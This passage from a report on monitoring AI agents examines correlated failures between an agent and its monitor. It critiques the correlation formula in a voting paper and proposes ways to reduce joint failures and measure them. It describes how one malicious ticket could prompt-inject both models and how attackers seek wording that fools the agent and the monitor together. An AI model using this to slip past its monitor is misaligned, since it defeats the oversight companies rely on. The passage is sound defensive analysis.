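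Monitoring an agent differs from these tests in several ways, some of which favour the monitor. Checking an agent's work can be much easier than doing it. The support agent must work out why a shop is slow, while its monitor may only need to check whether an email contains another customer's name. A monitor can notice a forbidden action without reproducing the agent's reasoning, and it may also have records that the agent lacked.

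Other differences make the monitor's job harder. A malicious ticket, unlike a benchmark question, may contain an attacker's instructions, and the same sentence could persuade both models if both read it. The benchmarks also measure correlation on common errors, whereas a high assurance level concerns rare failures. That correlation may not hold for rare failures, and the code experiments suggest that it may rise in unusual cases. If the monitor is a copy of the agent's model, further training could also change both in the same harmful way, as with emergent misalignment.

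The question-answering tests are therefore good evidence against assuming that models fail independently, even when the models come from different companies. But the tests do not measure how likely a particular monitor is to miss a particular agent's wrong deletion.

### A voting calculation

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voting method that depends heavily on models failing independently. The method divides a task into small steps, has several models perform each step and takes the majority's answer. Its target of 3.4 defects per million opportunities comes from the Six Sigma manufacturing standard.

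Suppose 13 models vote independently and each errs 5% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least seven models err at once. The probability of this, P_ind, is the sum of the binomial terms for seven to 13 errors, which is about 1.03 per million and well within the target.

Patel and colleagues allow for correlated errors with the formula

P ≤ *ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)P_ind,

where *p* is the error rate of one model and *ρ* is the correlation between errors. The formula describes a system in which all the voters share one outcome with probability *ρ* and otherwise err independently. Keeping the result within a target *T* requires

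*ρ* ≤ (*T* − P_ind) / (*p* − P_ind).

For 13 voters, the maximum tolerable correlation is (0.0000034 − 0.00000103) / (0.05 − 0.00000103), or about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues instead give the formula as (*p* − *T*) / (*p* − P_ind), which is 1 minus the correct expression and makes an extremely fragile system look robust. They report a maximum of about 0.99 for 11 voters, but 11 voters miss the target even with no correlation, because P_ind is then about 5.8 per million and the target is 3.4 per million.

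They report correlations of 0.42 for repeated samples from one model and about 0.08 across model families. Putting these values into their formula gives the following limits on wrong majorities per million steps:

| Voters | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.08 | Correlation of 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,158 | 5,065 | 21,672 |
| 9 | 33 | 4,031 | 21,019 |
| 13 | 1 | 4,001 | 21,001 |

Using different model families is worthwhile, and all these figures are lower than a single model's 50,000 errors per million. But with a correlation of 0.08, going from 5 voters to 13 barely helps. The formula's result cannot fall below *ρp*, which is 4,000 per million, however many voters are added.

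Patel and colleagues nevertheless report exactly 3.4 defects per million for their complete system, which starts with five voters and adds more only when the vote is contested. Even if errors were independent, at least four of the first five voters would be wrong about 30 times per million. If those voters gave the same wrong answer, the system would accept it without calling more. The system can therefore achieve 3.4 defects per million only if wrong voters seldom agree, which the evidence from Kim and colleagues makes doubtful.

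The formula isn't an upper limit for every pattern of errors, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often seven of the 13 voters are wrong together. If shared mistakes never involved more than six voters, the majority would always be right. If they always involved exactly seven, the same pairwise correlation of 0.08 would allow a wrong majority in about 2.3% of steps, nearly six times the formula's figure. A company that relies on voting should therefore measure how often the majority is wrong as well as how correlated the errors are between pairs.

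### Ways to reduce joint failures

Using a model from a different developer is the easiest remedy, and the evidence supports a modest benefit. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, mixing models nearly doubled the share of the possible gain that voting achieved. But a company can lose more from using a weaker model than it gains from diversity. Groups of five solutions from a single model were correct 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups, because the individual solutions in the single-model groups were better. A company should therefore choose a monitor based on how it performs on the agent's mistakes rather than on who developed it.

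Giving the monitor different inputs from the agent addresses causes of shared failure that remain even when the two models come from different developers. If the monitor reads the proposed action and the company's own records but never the ticket, hidden text in the ticket cannot reach it directly. The scaffold should also withhold the agent's explanation of its action, since a model that has accepted a false claim may repeat it persuasively. With these restrictions, the monitor will lack some context and raise more false alarms. Using different prompts and developers will not help if both models rely on the same incorrect ownership record.

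A system that uses different inputs also needs a sound way to combine them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car's cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor) detected her more than five seconds before the impact. As the system switched between sensors and their classifications changed, it identified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never established a path for her, so it did not predict the collision.

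A system with a safe state can switch to it whenever its components disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The support agent could do the same by holding an action for an engineer whenever the monitor disagrees. Both models must then make compatible mistakes before harm occurs, but engineers have to deal with every false alarm.

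A monitor's disagreement is more informative when its task is narrower. Asking "Is this email acceptable?" may lead the monitor to repeat the agent's whole judgement, including any misunderstanding. Asking "Does this email name a customer other than its recipient?" requires much less judgement, and the check is easier to test. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar suggestion for cars, in which a safety system would detect objects and keep clear of them without identifying them. They caution that credible assurance is still hard to provide for the simpler system. Narrow questions also leave gaps, because no finite list of them covers every way an email can mislead.

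Where code can check the important fact, a conventional guard is the stronger remedy because its developers can argue that it may be perfect, and it doesn't share a model's training data. A model-based monitor in front of the guard is then needed only to reduce interruptions, so modest evidence of independence is enough. A conventional guard can't stop misleading emails or other harms that code cannot recognise.

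In those cases, the company can measure joint failures directly. Suppose it runs the support agent on 300,000 test tickets, and reviewers who cannot see the monitor's verdicts find 300 harmful emails. The company then checks how many of those 300 the monitor approved:

| Test of the monitor | Missed | Implied joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful emails written by staff | 3, or 1% | 1 in 100,000 tickets |
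| 300 harmful emails produced by the agent | 24, or 8% | 8 in 100,000 tickets |

The numbers are invented, but a test with staff-written emails would not reveal the difference between the rows. The second row needs no assumption of independence, because it counts the emails on which both components failed. This method takes a lot of work. Reviewers must find the agent's mistakes among 300,000 tickets, and even if the monitor approved none of the 300 harmful emails, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 1%. For deletions, reviewers could get many of the agent's mistakes from the guard's log of refused requests without extra work.

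Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers can establish modest confidence in independence this way, and can detect signs that it is absent. Engineers cannot establish a rate as low as one in 100 million this way, and the rate they measure applies only to the tested pair of models and to tickets like those in the test. An attacker will look for wording that defeats both components, so the company also needs testers who try to deceive the agent and the monitor with the same ticket. The company needs to repeat both kinds of test when it adopts a new version of either model.
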